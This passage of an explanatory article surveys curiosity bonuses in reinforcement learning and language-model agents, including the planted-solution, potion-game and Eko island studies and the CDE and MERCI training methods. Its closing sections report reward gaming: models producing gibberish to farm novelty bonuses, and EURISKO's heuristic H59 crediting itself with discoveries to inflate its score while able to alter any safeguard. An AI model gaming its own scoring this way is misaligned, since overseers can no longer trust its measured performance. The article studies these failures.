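Badia and colleagues used a toy problem to show how a bonus can interfere with the task. An agent starts in a room of 15 × 15 squares that is empty except for one coin. Reaching the coin earns the agent 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 200 steps.

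Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 0.01 per step. If it takes the coin after 10 steps, it gets 1 + 0.10 = 1.10 points. If it wanders for all 200 steps, it gets 2 points without the coin, or 3 if it takes the coin on the last step. It therefore scores highest by waiting until the last step to take the coin.

Discounting changes this calculation, because a delayed coin is worth less. Each step of delay costs a fraction 1 − γ of the coin's value, so delay pays only if:

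bonus per step > (1 − γ) × reward for finishing

With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01, and the agent in the example is indifferent. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to 0.001, so a more far-sighted agent is easier to distract. This is a good reason to give the most curious policies the lowest discount factors, as Never Give Up and Agent57 do.

One remedy is a bonus that fades, such as 0.1/√n for each square, where n counts visits across all episodes. With γ = 0.99, the bonus falls to the threshold after 100 visits to every square, which takes about 22,500 steps, or 112 full episodes. With γ = 0.999, it takes 100 times as long. For worlds small enough to count every state, the theorem by Strehl and Littman limits how many poor steps such an agent takes. No such guarantee covers a neural network that estimates novelty from pictures. Bellemare and colleagues found that a faster-fading bonus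 of 1/n did poorly across the Atari games, and suspected that it shrank too abruptly.

Another remedy is the one in Never Give Up, where the β = 0 policy pursues only the task but learns from everything the curious policies find. In a small world where the agent keeps trying every action in every state, standard theory guarantees that this kind of learning reaches the best task policy, however the explorers behave. But in the coin room, Never Give Up's task policy got worse as the curiosity weight grew, because one network had to estimate very different values for the different policies. Agent57 uses two networks, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses, and adds their outputs:

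value = task value + β × curiosity value

This separation made the task policy much less sensitive to the size of the bonus. Without it, Agent57's performance on ten difficult games fell by more than 20%. The largest gain was in Surround, where capturing the opponent earns a point but also ends the opportunity to explore new situations. Never Give Up had played Surround no better than chance.

In 2022, Chen and colleagues proposed maximising task reward plus curiosity reward only among policies that achieve the best possible task score. Since nobody knows that score in advance, the agent trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its score as the standard. When the curious policy falls behind, the task gets more weight. While neither policy has found any task reward, the constraint has no effect and the agent is free to explore. They reported consistent gains across 61 Atari games.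 An exact solution would lose no task score, but the agent only has estimates of both scores, and a poor task-only policy sets a low standard. The constraint also protects only what the task reward measures. For example, if a late coin counts as much as an early one, the agent can still wander for 199 steps before collecting it.

The strongest guarantee comes from a bonus whose total is the same whatever the agent does. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in it:

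r_shaping = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode, each potential is added at one step and subtracted at the next. If the final state has a potential of zero, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This total is the same for every policy, so the best policy for the task stays the best. The original proof did not cover most curiosity rewards, which change as the agent learns. In 2024, Forbes and colleagues extended it to a wider class of rewards and showed how to convert an ordinary curiosity reward into potential-based form. In the simplest conversion, the agent receives its usual bonuses, and their total is subtracted at the final step. The agent that earned 2 points by wandering in the coin room then loses 2 points at the end.

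Such bonuses help only while the agent has not yet learned to expect the later deductions that cancel them. An agent that foresaw the deductions would gain nothing by pursuing the bonuses. The method therefore guarantees that the bonuses don't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee how quickly the agent finds that policy. Forbes and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds, where it kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. These results are much weaker evidence than a test on 60 games.

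### Robots that learn commands

Curiosity can also help an agent learn reusable skills. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) trained simulated robots to obey commands such as "push red pillar left". Each robot resembled a small truck crane, with a 16 × 16 pixel camera and 16 touch sensors. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. The robots practised 60 of these, and the researchers tested them on the other 120.

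The robot earned a task reward for obeying a command. The curiosity reward measured how much each observation changed the robot's beliefs about its hidden surroundings, a form of information gain. After 60,000 rounds of training, robots with the curiosity reward succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without it. Both figures are averages over ten robots.

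Curiosity mostly made the robots learn faster. The robots that Tinker and colleagues trained without curiosity reached 80.8% after 120,000 rounds. 헤럴드경제's *Curiosity made robots learn like children*, a Korean news report on the *Science Advances* version, gives only the comparison at 60,000 rounds, which makes curiosity look more essential than it was. Even so, halving the training time would matter a lot on a real robot, where every attempt takes time and wears out parts.

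The success rates from 5% to 90% in the news report come from a different experiment, in which the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands, so that "watch magenta pillar" meant "be near green pole" and vice versa. The ten robots averaged 51% on these two exceptions. Nine of them did well at first, then got worse as they applied the general rule, and later recovered, much as children say "goed" after they have learned "went".

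The set-up suited curiosity unusually well because a tutor's voice named whatever goal a robot achieved, even if it was the wrong one. The full curiosity reward included curiosity about this voice, so robots had a reason to achieve goals they hadn't been told to pursue. Robots that were curious only about sight, touch and the position of their arm did better than robots without curiosity, but not as well as those that were also curious about the voice.

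The range of commands mattered too. With four verbs, four colours and three shapes, curious robots that again practised a third of the commands succeeded on only 29% of the rest. Curiosity could speed up practice, but the robots still needed a larger vocabulary to learn how words combine.

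## Are today's language-model agents curious?

An agent built on a language model usually has no curiosity reward. It gets an instruction, and a program lets it run commands, read the results and continue from there. It may still open files that nobody mentioned or try a command to see what happens. This looks like curiosity, but Amayuelas and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that it isn't, because these agents vary what they write and do without improving a model of their surroundings.

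A language model in use turns its context (the text it has been given and has written so far) into a probability for each possible next token, without changing its weights. Designers can make the choice of token more random, generate many answers and keep the best, or add documents to the context. These methods change the output, but seeing the result of an action doesn't change the function from context to probabilities. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore say that language-model agents explore "stochastically", by chance variation.

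They would call an agent curious only if it met the first four requirements below. The fifth applies when nobody tells the agent what to study. They also suggest tests for the first four that don't require looking inside the system.

| Requirement | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Ask for a prediction before each action and score it against what happens |
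| Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes | Its errors on fresh cases fall by more than those of an agent that missed the observations |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn | Among actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, until someone switches off its intrinsic signal |
| It keeps the improvement beyond its context | Its predictions stay accurate after a reset of the context, but not after a reset that also wipes its lasting memory |
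| It decides for itself what to investigate | None |

Suppose an agent is studying a new material. If it explores stochastically, it lists varied hypotheses, tests them in any order, and adds the failures to its context. If it is curious, it works out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, runs the most informative experiment, and uses the result to choose the next.

By this standard, Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, is not curious. It saves and reuses programs that worked, but no part of it scores predictions about the game, so it can't choose actions to improve those predictions. The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects, doesn't meet the fifth requirement because people choose the field it works in.

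*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It keeps a set of hypotheses in plain English about how its environment responds, and a language model with fixed weights revises them as results come in. There is no task reward, so the hypotheses alone determine what the system tries next. Amayuelas and colleagues say it meets the first four requirements but not the fifth, because people specify the environment that the hypotheses are about.

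Levy and colleagues tried several intrinsic rewards. Prediction error worked better than learning progress, apparently because learning progress was hard to estimate, as expected from the earlier arithmetic.

### Finding the answer and ignoring it

Suppose an agent fixing a program lists the files in its folder and sees one called "solution.sh". A curious agent would presumably look inside. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions like this in three sets of tasks. In AppWorld, where the agent runs errands in simulated apps, they added a command described as returning the complete solution to the task. They counted how often the solution appeared in the agent's context, and how often the agent opened it, ran it or otherwise referred to it in a command.

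| Tasks | Solution seen | Solution used | Solved, nothing planted | Solved, solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 81.2 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 98.2 | 17.4 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| AppWorld (errands in apps) | 97.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 43.1 |

*Percentage of runs, for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.*

The file's name had little effect. In one version of the software test, the name was an instruction to read the file first because it solved this specific task. The agent saw the name in about 95% of runs but used the file in only 7%.

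To check whether the agents ignored the solution because they suspected a trap, Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each time they saw it. The model found no run in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. In more than 96% of the software-test runs where the agent didn't use the solution, the agent never mentioned it. On Terminal-Bench, prompting the agent to reflect on what it had just seen raised use of the solution from 37% to 53%, and telling it to run the file raised use to 95%. So the agents could use the solution, but often didn't without being prompted.

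Another possible explanation is that training has taught models to leave answer files alone because opening them looks like cheating, even if their reasoning never mentions this. A cleaner test would use a planted clue that helps with the task but isn't the answer.

The results also vary more between models than the paper's summary suggests. Engländer and colleagues write that in most runs, agents ignored the solutions they found, even under the best conditions. This is true of gpt-oss-120b, but GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Command A Reasoning used the solution in about 63% of the Terminal-Bench runs in which they saw it.

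Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 11% of runs to 37%. Telling it to investigate every file it found raised use from 23% to 37%, and its score on the ordinary version of the test from 40.0% to 44.5%. But an agent can score higher while following up on fewer discoveries. In the software test, giving the agent a file editor raised its score from 46.9% to 50.9% and lowered its use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suspect that an agent with an editor goes straight to editing, as it learned to do in training, and spends less effort examining its surroundings.

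They also compared two versions of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld, one trained on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of command-line jobs. The first solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but the second solved slightly more when any success in ten attempts counted, so its attempts evidently differed more from each other. The second was also more likely to use the planted solution at least once in ten attempts (41.5% against 26.9%). Three training methods aimed directly at the missing habit, one of which removed files and put them back partway through a task, did not increase use of the solutions.

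### Choosing what to learn

The agents in that study were assigned a task, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own goals in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They made a text version of a game that 175 people had already played and ran each of five models through it 50 times.

The player is an apprentice alchemist with six potions to make. Each potion needs either two or four ingredients in the right order. On each turn, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe, and learns whether it worked. After some practice, the player gets 144 free turns, followed by a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones whose recipes the player can work out from the others. People got no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

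The surprise test matters because a player can look successful without learning much. Someone who finds one recipe and brews it for the rest of the game will be right on nearly every turn but know only one potion in six. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did something like this, succeeding more often than people during the free turns but less often in the test. People were right on 40% of their free turns and 64% of the test questions about familiar potions.

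Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, although it improved when the potions became acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly everything right in the test on the familiar potions, and its habits were the most like people's. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, did worse than people both during the game and in the test.

Most models repeated the previous turn's potion more often than people did, and several favoured whichever potion was listed first. Runs of the same model were also more alike than people are. These findings are a problem for systems such as OMNI, which use a language model to stand in for human interests. They are weaker evidence about curiosity, since an agent could be very curious without choosing potions as a student would. The drop between the free turns and the test is more relevant, because the models that showed it did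 not learn most of what they could have.

The amount of reasoning made some difference here too. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the main comparison. When Molinaro and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Qwen3 to think through each turn, the drop became somewhat smaller. Gemini, given the same request, repeated itself less than people did and cycled through the potions more. Asking the models to act as human participants had little effect.

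### Thirty hours on an island

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers gave the coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, a simulated body on an island and no task, and named the resulting agent Eko. The island has raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and Eko perceives all of it as text. Eko can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

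Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared the agent's context. Only the agent's own files remained, including one for events and one for knowledge. Whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted.

Thirteen agents spent 30 hours each on the island. They built towers, climbed, drew patterns with the cubes, and bowled with the rock. Almost all of them found that throwing the rock hard enough produces new cubes, an effect the researchers had built in to see whether agents would discover it. At least six found that an object thrown mid-jump flies much higher, which the researchers didn't know. One agent suspected that a thrown object inherits the thrower's speed, so it predicted that a throw made while falling would not go as high, tried it, and was right.

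Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent, and thirteen fresh copies with blank memory files, an hour on each of four goals. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, the island's highest point, and the fresh copies put 3.5. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the fresh copies. The experienced agents were also more likely to land a block on the Spire without climbing a platform. They were no better at building a single tall tower, perhaps because an hour is long enough for a fresh copy to learn how.

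Both groups had identical weights, so the difference had to come from the files. To test this, the researchers erased every mention of one item from an agent's memory and ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal.

| What they erased | Effect |
|---|---|
| The rock trick, from agent 2 | Five-block towers fell from six to two; no change on the other goals |
| The mid-jump throw, from agent 1 | Landing a block on the Spire took 19 minutes instead of one, but more objects ended up there |
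| A false belief that placing blocks is unreliable, from agent 7 | Its tallest tower got taller |

These three agents were hand-picked, so the size of the effects may not be typical. But the first result clearly shows that a particular note carried a particular skill. The third shows that notes can also preserve mistakes. Agent 12 recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, advised itself not to waste time on it, and never got onto a platform in 30 hours.

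The agents' instructions may explain some of this behaviour. One file described the agent as naturally curious, easily bored, and in love with exploring and learning. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with the other instructions shortened, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. However, these agents still had the memory files, whose opening notes explain how to record a hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. They apparently still got the automatic messages too. The researchers did not compare how well the agents later performed.

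The choice of model seems to matter more. Agents running GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even though they had the full instructions, including the part about curiosity. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files.

Even the Claude agents didn't always act as if they were rewarded for learning. One spent most of its second fifteen hours laying out a different pattern every hour, and agent 12 drew figures in twenty-five sessions in a row. These activities were varied, but they probably taught the agents little about the island.

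The experiment also had no comparison group that spent 30 hours acting at random or practising tasks set by someone else. It therefore shows that experience on the island helped and that the agents could store what they learned, but not that they chose their experiences well.

### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures this kind of exploration. Its interactive environments come without instructions, so a system has to try things to find out what its actions do and what counts as success. People can solve all of the environments.

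A high score would be good evidence that an agent can learn from what it observes in an unfamiliar environment. But the score rewards solving the environments, so an agent could do well by learning only what it needs to solve them.

### Does learning from context count?

One reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a language model does update as it reads, because its predictions improve as results accumulate in the context. Some researchers interpret this as approximate Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it can satisfy their first two requirements, but object that better predictions don't by themselves make the agent choose informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the context is gone. The in-context rewards that Elmoznino and colleagues tested are a step towards the third requirement, though only where actions don't change the environment.

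The argument about fixed weights is mostly about definitions. Laplace's rule, which the agent in the three-screen example uses, also applies the same formula to every history, yet its forecasts for the pattern screen improve. The relevant test is whether the whole system predicts better after an observation than before it, wherever it stores what it learned. The fourth requirement is also partly a matter of definition. A person with severe amnesia can be curious about a noise in the next room and forget it within the hour. Keeping the knowledge makes curiosity more useful, but it seems odd to make it part of the definition.

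Training can change the weights too, sometimes with curiosity bonuses, but this usually happens before the agent meets the situation it has to explore.

Experiments can test whether an agent's predictions improve and whether they survive a reset. Eko comes close to passing the memory test, since its skills survived hourly resets and one vanished when the researchers deleted the notes about it. But the researchers measured performance on goals, while the suggested test measures predictions. In the planted-solution study, Engländer and colleagues measured whether agents used a file, so their results provide little evidence about prediction either way. Amayuelas and colleagues nonetheless cite the study as evidence that agents don't measurably improve their predictions.

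The main disagreement is over the third requirement, whether agents choose actions for what they expect to learn. The planted solutions and the potion game suggest that the models tested there often don't, while Eko's experiment with throws suggests that agents sometimes do. The suggested test, switching off the intrinsic signal, can't settle this for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows where the model's signal is, if it has one. Removing the description of Eko as curious was a rough substitute, and it made no clear difference.

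A simple version of the test could use the three screens. An agent would choose a screen on each turn and predict its next bit, with no reward for being right. If it acted to learn, it would soon leave the blank screen, give up on static after a while, and watch the pattern only until it could predict it. If it chose at random, it would keep dividing its time evenly among the three. The screens would have to be disguised, because a language model's training data probably includes the idea that curious agents are supposed to ignore static.

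## How is curiosity built into the training of language models?

Designers can give a language model a curiosity bonus during training. They mostly do this in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program gives it a reward, such as 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in the same terms as any other reinforcement learning agent. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives only after the last token. This resembles the blind cliff walk, except that the model has already learned from human writing, so it doesn't start with random actions.

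A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same problem and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

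### Why a model settles early

Suppose a model nearly always solves a kind of problem in one way and tries a second way in 5% of its responses. A group of eight responses then has a 34% chance of including the second way. Each success with the first way makes that way more likely and the second less likely. Once the second way appears in only 1% of responses, only 8% of groups include it, so the model may hardly ever learn that the second way works on harder problems. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse.

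Training can improve a model's accuracy while reducing the variety of its answers. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) extended ordinary GRPO training from 120 steps to 260 and tested the model on six sets of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 40.5% to 41.0%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. (They report the earlier share as 65.8%, but their six scores average 65.2%.) Training another model to write database queries raised its accuracy on a test called Spider from 69.0% to 74.7% when it gave only its most likely answer. But the share of problems it solved in sixteen attempts fell from 94.6% to 82.9%.

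### What makes an answer new?

Counting identical responses doesn't help, because a proof with one word changed counts as new even though its idea is the same. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried a coarser count. They summarised each response as a list of numbers taken from the model's hidden layers, reduced the list to a short code, and gave responses with rarer codes a larger bonus. But most responses ended up with the same code or neighbouring ones, so the bonus hardly distinguished between them.

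### Rewarding surprising answers

Dai and colleagues then used the model's own probabilities. Their bonus B is the average surprisal of the T tokens in a response:

B = −(1/T) × sum over tokens of log p(token | earlier text)

The full reward limits this bonus:

reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

Here r is the task reward, α scales the surprisal, and ω is a weight that falls during training. The cap, |r|/κ, limits the bonus to a set fraction of the task reward's size. Dai and colleagues set α to 1 and κ to 3, so with r = ±1 the bonus can't exceed 1/3 when ω is 1. The table uses ω = 1 and natural logarithms.

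| Response | Average surprisal | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unusual | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, unusual | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, gibberish | 3.0 | 2.00 | −0.67 |

An unusual correct answer and an equally unusual wrong one get the same bonus, so their rewards differ by 2 points with or without the cap. Without the cap, the gibberish would get a higher reward than any of the correct answers. With it, wrong answers get at most −0.67 and correct ones at least 1.

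The bonus also leaves familiar mistakes with a lower reward than unusual ones. A common alternative, the entropy bonus, can't do this because it is the same whichever token the model picks. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%. The entropy is 0.33 for either choice, but the surprisal is 0.11 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The two bonuses are equal on average.

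The second half of CDE applies to PPO, an older algorithm that trains a critic. The critic is a network that estimates how much reward an unfinished response will earn. Dai and colleagues gave it several output heads that each make their own estimate, and used the standard deviation of the estimates as a bonus. Like the disagreement between world models in earlier systems, this bonus shrinks as data accumulate. The researchers proved that in a simplified linear setting, it approaches a multiple of a count-based bonus. In practice, the heads' estimates differed less from one another as training went on, and differed more on questions from other sources than on the training questions.

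They tested the two bonuses separately on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training | Average of four tests, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, any of 16 | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.2 | 20.8 | 41.9 | 21.0 | 39.2 |
| GRPO with surprisal bonus | 50.6 | 23.3 | 48.5 | 23.5 | 42.5 |
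| PPO | 46.5 | 17.8 | 36.0 | 17.5 | 33.7 |
| PPO with 4 heads | 48.5 | 21.5 | 35.5 | 21.5 | 45.5 |
| PPO with 16 heads | 48.6 | 20.5 | 41.9 | 20.0 | 38.8 |

*Percentage of problems solved.*

The gains are small but fairly consistent on a single attempt and erratic over 16 attempts, where four heads made no real difference on the 2024 problems but added about 12 points, or three to four problems, on the 2025 ones. A second table in the paper lists 40.3 rather than 42.5 for what appears to be the same surprisal-bonus model on AIME 2025, so differences of two points may not mean much.

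The surprisal bonus helped only if its weight fell during training. With a constant weight, the model averaged 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then removed the bonus abruptly. Dai and colleagues also found that in ordinary GRPO training, the model started out more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training, so the model's confidence remained a useful sign of whether an answer was right.

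### Counting with coin flips

MERCI, the method in *Count Counts*, estimates how often the model has reached a similar point in its reasoning. A second copy of the language model, with a small network attached, reads each response. At every token, the program flips 20 coins, records each as 1 or −1, and trains the small network to predict the results from the text so far. The network can't predict a fair coin, so its best output is the average of the flips it has seen at that point. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After 100 visits, the averages are close to zero and their squares are typically about 0.01. The mean square of the outputs therefore estimates 1/N, where N is the number of visits, and the network extends this estimate to similar texts.

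Zhang and colleagues treat 1/N as the variance of the model's estimate of the reward at that point. If the errors are independent, the variances add up over a response, so the square root should come last:

uncertainty of a response = √(sum over tokens of 1/N)

If a response has 100 tokens, each with a variance of 1, the square root of the summed variances is 10. Adding up the square roots instead would give 100 and exaggerate the uncertainty of long responses. In practice, Zhang and colleagues divide the sum by the response's length before taking the root, so this example scores 1 and length alone doesn't raise the score.

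The program then compares the responses to each problem and gives a bonus only to those with above-average uncertainty. It adds the bonus to the advantage, not to the reward. With the paper's settings, the bonus can increase a positive advantage or shrink a negative one by at most half.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in many attempts |
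|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.5 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2 | 67.4 |
| DAPO | 42.2 | 66.9 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9 | 69.0 |

*Average percentage of problems solved in six mathematics tests, with 8 to 256 attempts in the last column.*

MERCI improved single-attempt accuracy in all six tests with both algorithms. With many attempts and GRPO, it improved results in three tests and slightly lowered them in the other three. Most of the average gain came from AIME 2025, where the share of solved problems rose from 50% to 60%, or three more problems. These mixed results are a little surprising, since one would expect a method meant to broaden the search to help more, and more consistently, with many attempts than with one. Responses also became shorter, although training did not penalize length.

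On Spider, MERCI raised the accuracy of the database model's most likely answer from 74.7% to 78.0%. It also raised the share of problems the model solved within sixteen attempts from 82.9% to 85.6%, which recovered less than a quarter of the drop caused by GRPO training.

### Comparing whole responses

Measuring novelty token by token can miss the difference between a new strategy and an odd choice of words. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes i-MENTOR, also called IMAGINE, which measures the novelty of whole responses by applying random network distillation to them instead of to pictures. Like MERCI, i-MENTOR adds its bonus after GRPO has calculated the advantages, which leaves the comparison between right and wrong answers intact. According to Yang and colleagues, only wrong answers get the bonus. This makes sense if the aim is to steer the model away from approaches that keep failing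 without disturbing those that work.

Representation-based exploration, which Tuyls and colleagues introduced, compares the responses within one batch instead. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use it in four steps:

1. They average the model's last-layer activations over the tokens of a response, which gives one long list of numbers.
2. They rescale the list to length 1 and compress it to 256 numbers, h.
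3. They add up the directions that all the responses in the batch cover: Σ = λI + sum of hhᵀ.
4. They give each response the bonus hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which is large if few others point in its direction.

Here λ is a small constant that makes the calculation possible, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose seven of eight responses point in the same direction, the eighth is at right angles to them, and λ is 1. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/(1 + 7) = 0.125, and the eighth gets 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The method is still a form of counting, but a response can count partly towards several directions. The bonus depends only on the current batch, so if the model writes the same seven-and-one mixture in every batch, the eighth response gets the same bonus every time.

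### Rewarding a useful example

Motwani and colleagues add a second bonus, inspired by Schmidhuber's work on compression. They show the model one of its responses as an example and measure how much better it then predicts the others:

usefulness of y_i = sum over the other responses y_j of [L(y_j) − L(y_j given y_i)]

L is the average surprisal per token. If a story lowers L from 2.0 to 1.9 for each of seven other stories, its usefulness is 0.7. This measure has nearly the same form as the look-ahead reward that Elmoznino and colleagues studied. Unlike compression progress, usefulness doesn't require the model to learn anything, since the model's weights stay the same while it reads the example.

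Representation-based exploration favours the response least like the others, whereas the usefulness bonus favours a story that has enough in common with the others to help predict them. A near-copy of several other stories would score well on usefulness. The usefulness bonus should therefore work best as a check on representation-based exploration, because it gives little credit to a story that is different only because it makes no sense.

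The tests used Qwen3-4B for creative writing, which has no checkable answers. A frozen copy of the model compared pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, such as plot or dialogue, and the program added a new criterion every 100 steps.

| Training | Creative Writing v3, score | Creative Writing v3, wins | FictionBench, wins | LechMazur, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.1 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 80.9 |
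| Exploration bonus | 48.6 | 48.9 | 60.0 | 82.2 |
| Exploration and usefulness | 50.8 | 51.1 | 66.0 | 82.3 |

*Scores are out of 100. Wins are the percentage of comparisons won against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.*

The table hardly supports Motwani and colleagues' claim that the bonuses "sometimes offer strong gains, especially together". Together, the bonuses raised two scores by about one point but lowered the results of direct comparisons by 18 and 8 percentage points. Adding usefulness did improve on the exploration bonus alone in every column, as expected if it filters out pointless novelty. The results are also for single stories, so they don't show whether the bonuses would help a user who asked for several different stories.

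### When gibberish counts as new

A response made of random characters would score as novel on almost every measure above. Its tokens have high surprisal, the coin-flip network has rarely been trained on anything like it, and its activations probably point in a direction that no sensible response covers. A language model can generate endless responses like this, so it can act as its own noisy TV. Yang and colleagues warn that incoherent text can inflate novelty scores.

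MERCI applies three filters to its count-based bonuses for unfamiliar text. The first keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each response, the top 30% in the mathematics tests. The second drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones, since a new line of reasoning should be unfamiliar for more than one token. The third removes bonuses for text that doesn't help solve the problem, such as meaningless repetition, unnecessary computer code, or rare characters written only to earn the bonus. Without the third filter, single-attempt accuracy fell to 38.9% and success over many attempts to 63.8%, both below ordinary GRPO, which has no bonus. But people have to decide what counts as irrelevant, and a filter that removes bonuses for code in mathematics answers would be wrong for a model that is allowed to run it.

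Capping the curiosity bonus keeps gibberish from outscoring a correct answer, but the model may still learn to produce gibberish. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong, four of them familiar and four gibberish. With CDE's cap, the familiar responses each get a reward of −0.90 and the gibberish ones −0.67. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which turns this small difference into advantages of −1 and 1, so training makes the gibberish more likely. MERCI avoids this by limiting the bonus to a fraction of the original advantage, which is zero when every response is wrong. But it therefore gives no bonus on such problems, where new ideas are most needed.

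A designer could also give the bonus only to correct answers, since gibberish rarely ends in the right number. This has the same drawback on unsolved problems, where no answer would earn the bonus. If the program checks only the final answer, a model could also collect the bonus by writing a page of nonsense in the middle of a correct solution. i-MENTOR instead gives the bonus only to wrong answers, so it can still encourage exploration where every answer is wrong, but it depends more heavily on its novelty measure to tell new reasoning from noise.

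Training can lead a model to write strange text even without a novelty bonus. Motwani and colleagues trained one model against only a fixed list of criteria, and it began to insert stray symbols and non-English tokens into some of its stories.

### Is broader search a kind of curiosity?

One can object that these bonuses measure the model's output and not the world. An agent in a maze gets a surprise bonus when the maze turns out differently than the agent predicted. In CDE, the surprise is about the model's own choice of words, and the model would get the same bonus if the problem had no answer. CDE's bonus doesn't count as curiosity by the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, which requires predictions about how an environment responds.

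Zhang and colleagues partly accept the premise. They note that in a self-contained mathematics problem, adding a token to the text has only one possible result, so the model already knows exactly how its actions change its "world". They treat all the uncertainty as uncertainty about the reward. On this view, the whole aim is broader search, and a bonus is good if it leads the model to correct solutions it would otherwise have missed. The critic's disagreement in CDE is closer to curiosity in the stricter sense, because the estimates concern whether the checker will accept the answer, which is outside the text.

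If search is the aim, success over many attempts is the fairest test, and the evidence there is modest. CDE and MERCI both improved it on average in their main GRPO comparisons, but only by a few problems on small competition sets, and neither paper's results tables give the variation between repeated training runs. The models had only four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might benefit more or less. The tests also used self-contained problems, so we can't tell from them whether a model trained with such a bonus would explore more in an unfamiliar environment, such as the potion game or the island.

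## How can an agent cheat its own curiosity reward?

Lenat's program EURISKO gave everything in its knowledge base a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. One of the first heuristics it invented, H59, soon reached 999. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat was excited by H59 at first, and he saw how it worked only after watching it closely.

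Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, writes that the heuristic H59 had in effect "learned how to cheat". EURISKO evidently credited heuristics with the discoveries recorded under their names, so a rule that could write in those records could reach a high score without discovering anything or intending to deceive.

The fault was hard to fix because EURISKO's rules had access to all its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't change.

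The same kind of search had made EURISKO a champion at Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted the program to find such loopholes because he wanted to win, but a program that is good at finding them in a game may also find them in its own scoring.

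### A device that reveals its own key

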